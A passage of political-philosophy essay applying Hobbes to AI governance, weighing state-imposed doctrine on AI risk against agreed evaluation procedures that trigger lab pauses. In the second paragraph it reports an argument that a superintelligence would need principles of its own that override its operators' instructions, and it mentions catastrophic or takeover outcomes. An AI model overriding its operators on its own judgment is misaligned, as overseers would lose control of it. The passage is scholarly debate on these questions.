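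Hobbes thought a state could suppress doctrines that lead to war without suppressing any truth, because he believed no such doctrine can be true. We can't assume that about AI. If the worried forecasters were right and the state taught the sceptics' figure, it would silence the people whose warnings it most needed. Teaching the forecasters' figure would hold back useful technology for decades if the sceptics were right. The doctrine that best kept the peace between companies or countries could be wrong in either direction, and a state that had suppressed its critics would be slow to find out.

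AI would also change how much a sovereign depends on other people. Hobbes's king needed preachers and soldiers, who could refuse to obey him. Katzke and Futerman point out that we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders, and that a superintelligence would need principles of its own that override its operators' instructions. If it lacked these principles, a ruler who controlled it could enforce a doctrine without persuading anyone to help.

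Agreement on a fair procedure would be a less demanding remedy. Lloyd told Marshall that liberal systems require a principle for tolerating differences and a procedure for settling disputes, but not shared everyday beliefs. On her reading, Hobbes's argument can go almost that far, since he needs people to accept an arbiter's decisions but lets them do so for different reasons.

Some Islamist groups have become political parties without having to give up their faith, which is some evidence that bargains can move committed actors. Svensson also reports that East Asia has had fewer Islamist wars than other regions, possibly because Islamists there can take part in politics legally, while many African countries ban their parties. But the groups that agreed to stop fighting may have been the less committed ones, so the rest might not have accepted the same terms.

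A procedure for AI could use the kind of evidence that the forecasters identified. Developers and their critics would agree in advance which abilities an independent evaluator should look for, and what would happen if it found them, such as a six-month pause for every lab. People can accept this without agreeing about the danger. Those who expect the tests to find nothing get a guarantee against a pause for any lesser reason, and those who expect them to find a great deal know that the pause would then be automatic. A hawk can accept the procedure if China's labs face the same tests.

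They would have to trust the evaluator and be willing to lose. Voters accept defeat partly because the losing party can try again in a few years. A person who believes that the next model could kill everyone, or give a rival permanent control of the world, does not expect a second chance. That person may accept a procedure that can stop a project and review it later, but is much less likely to accept one that can approve an irreversible step.
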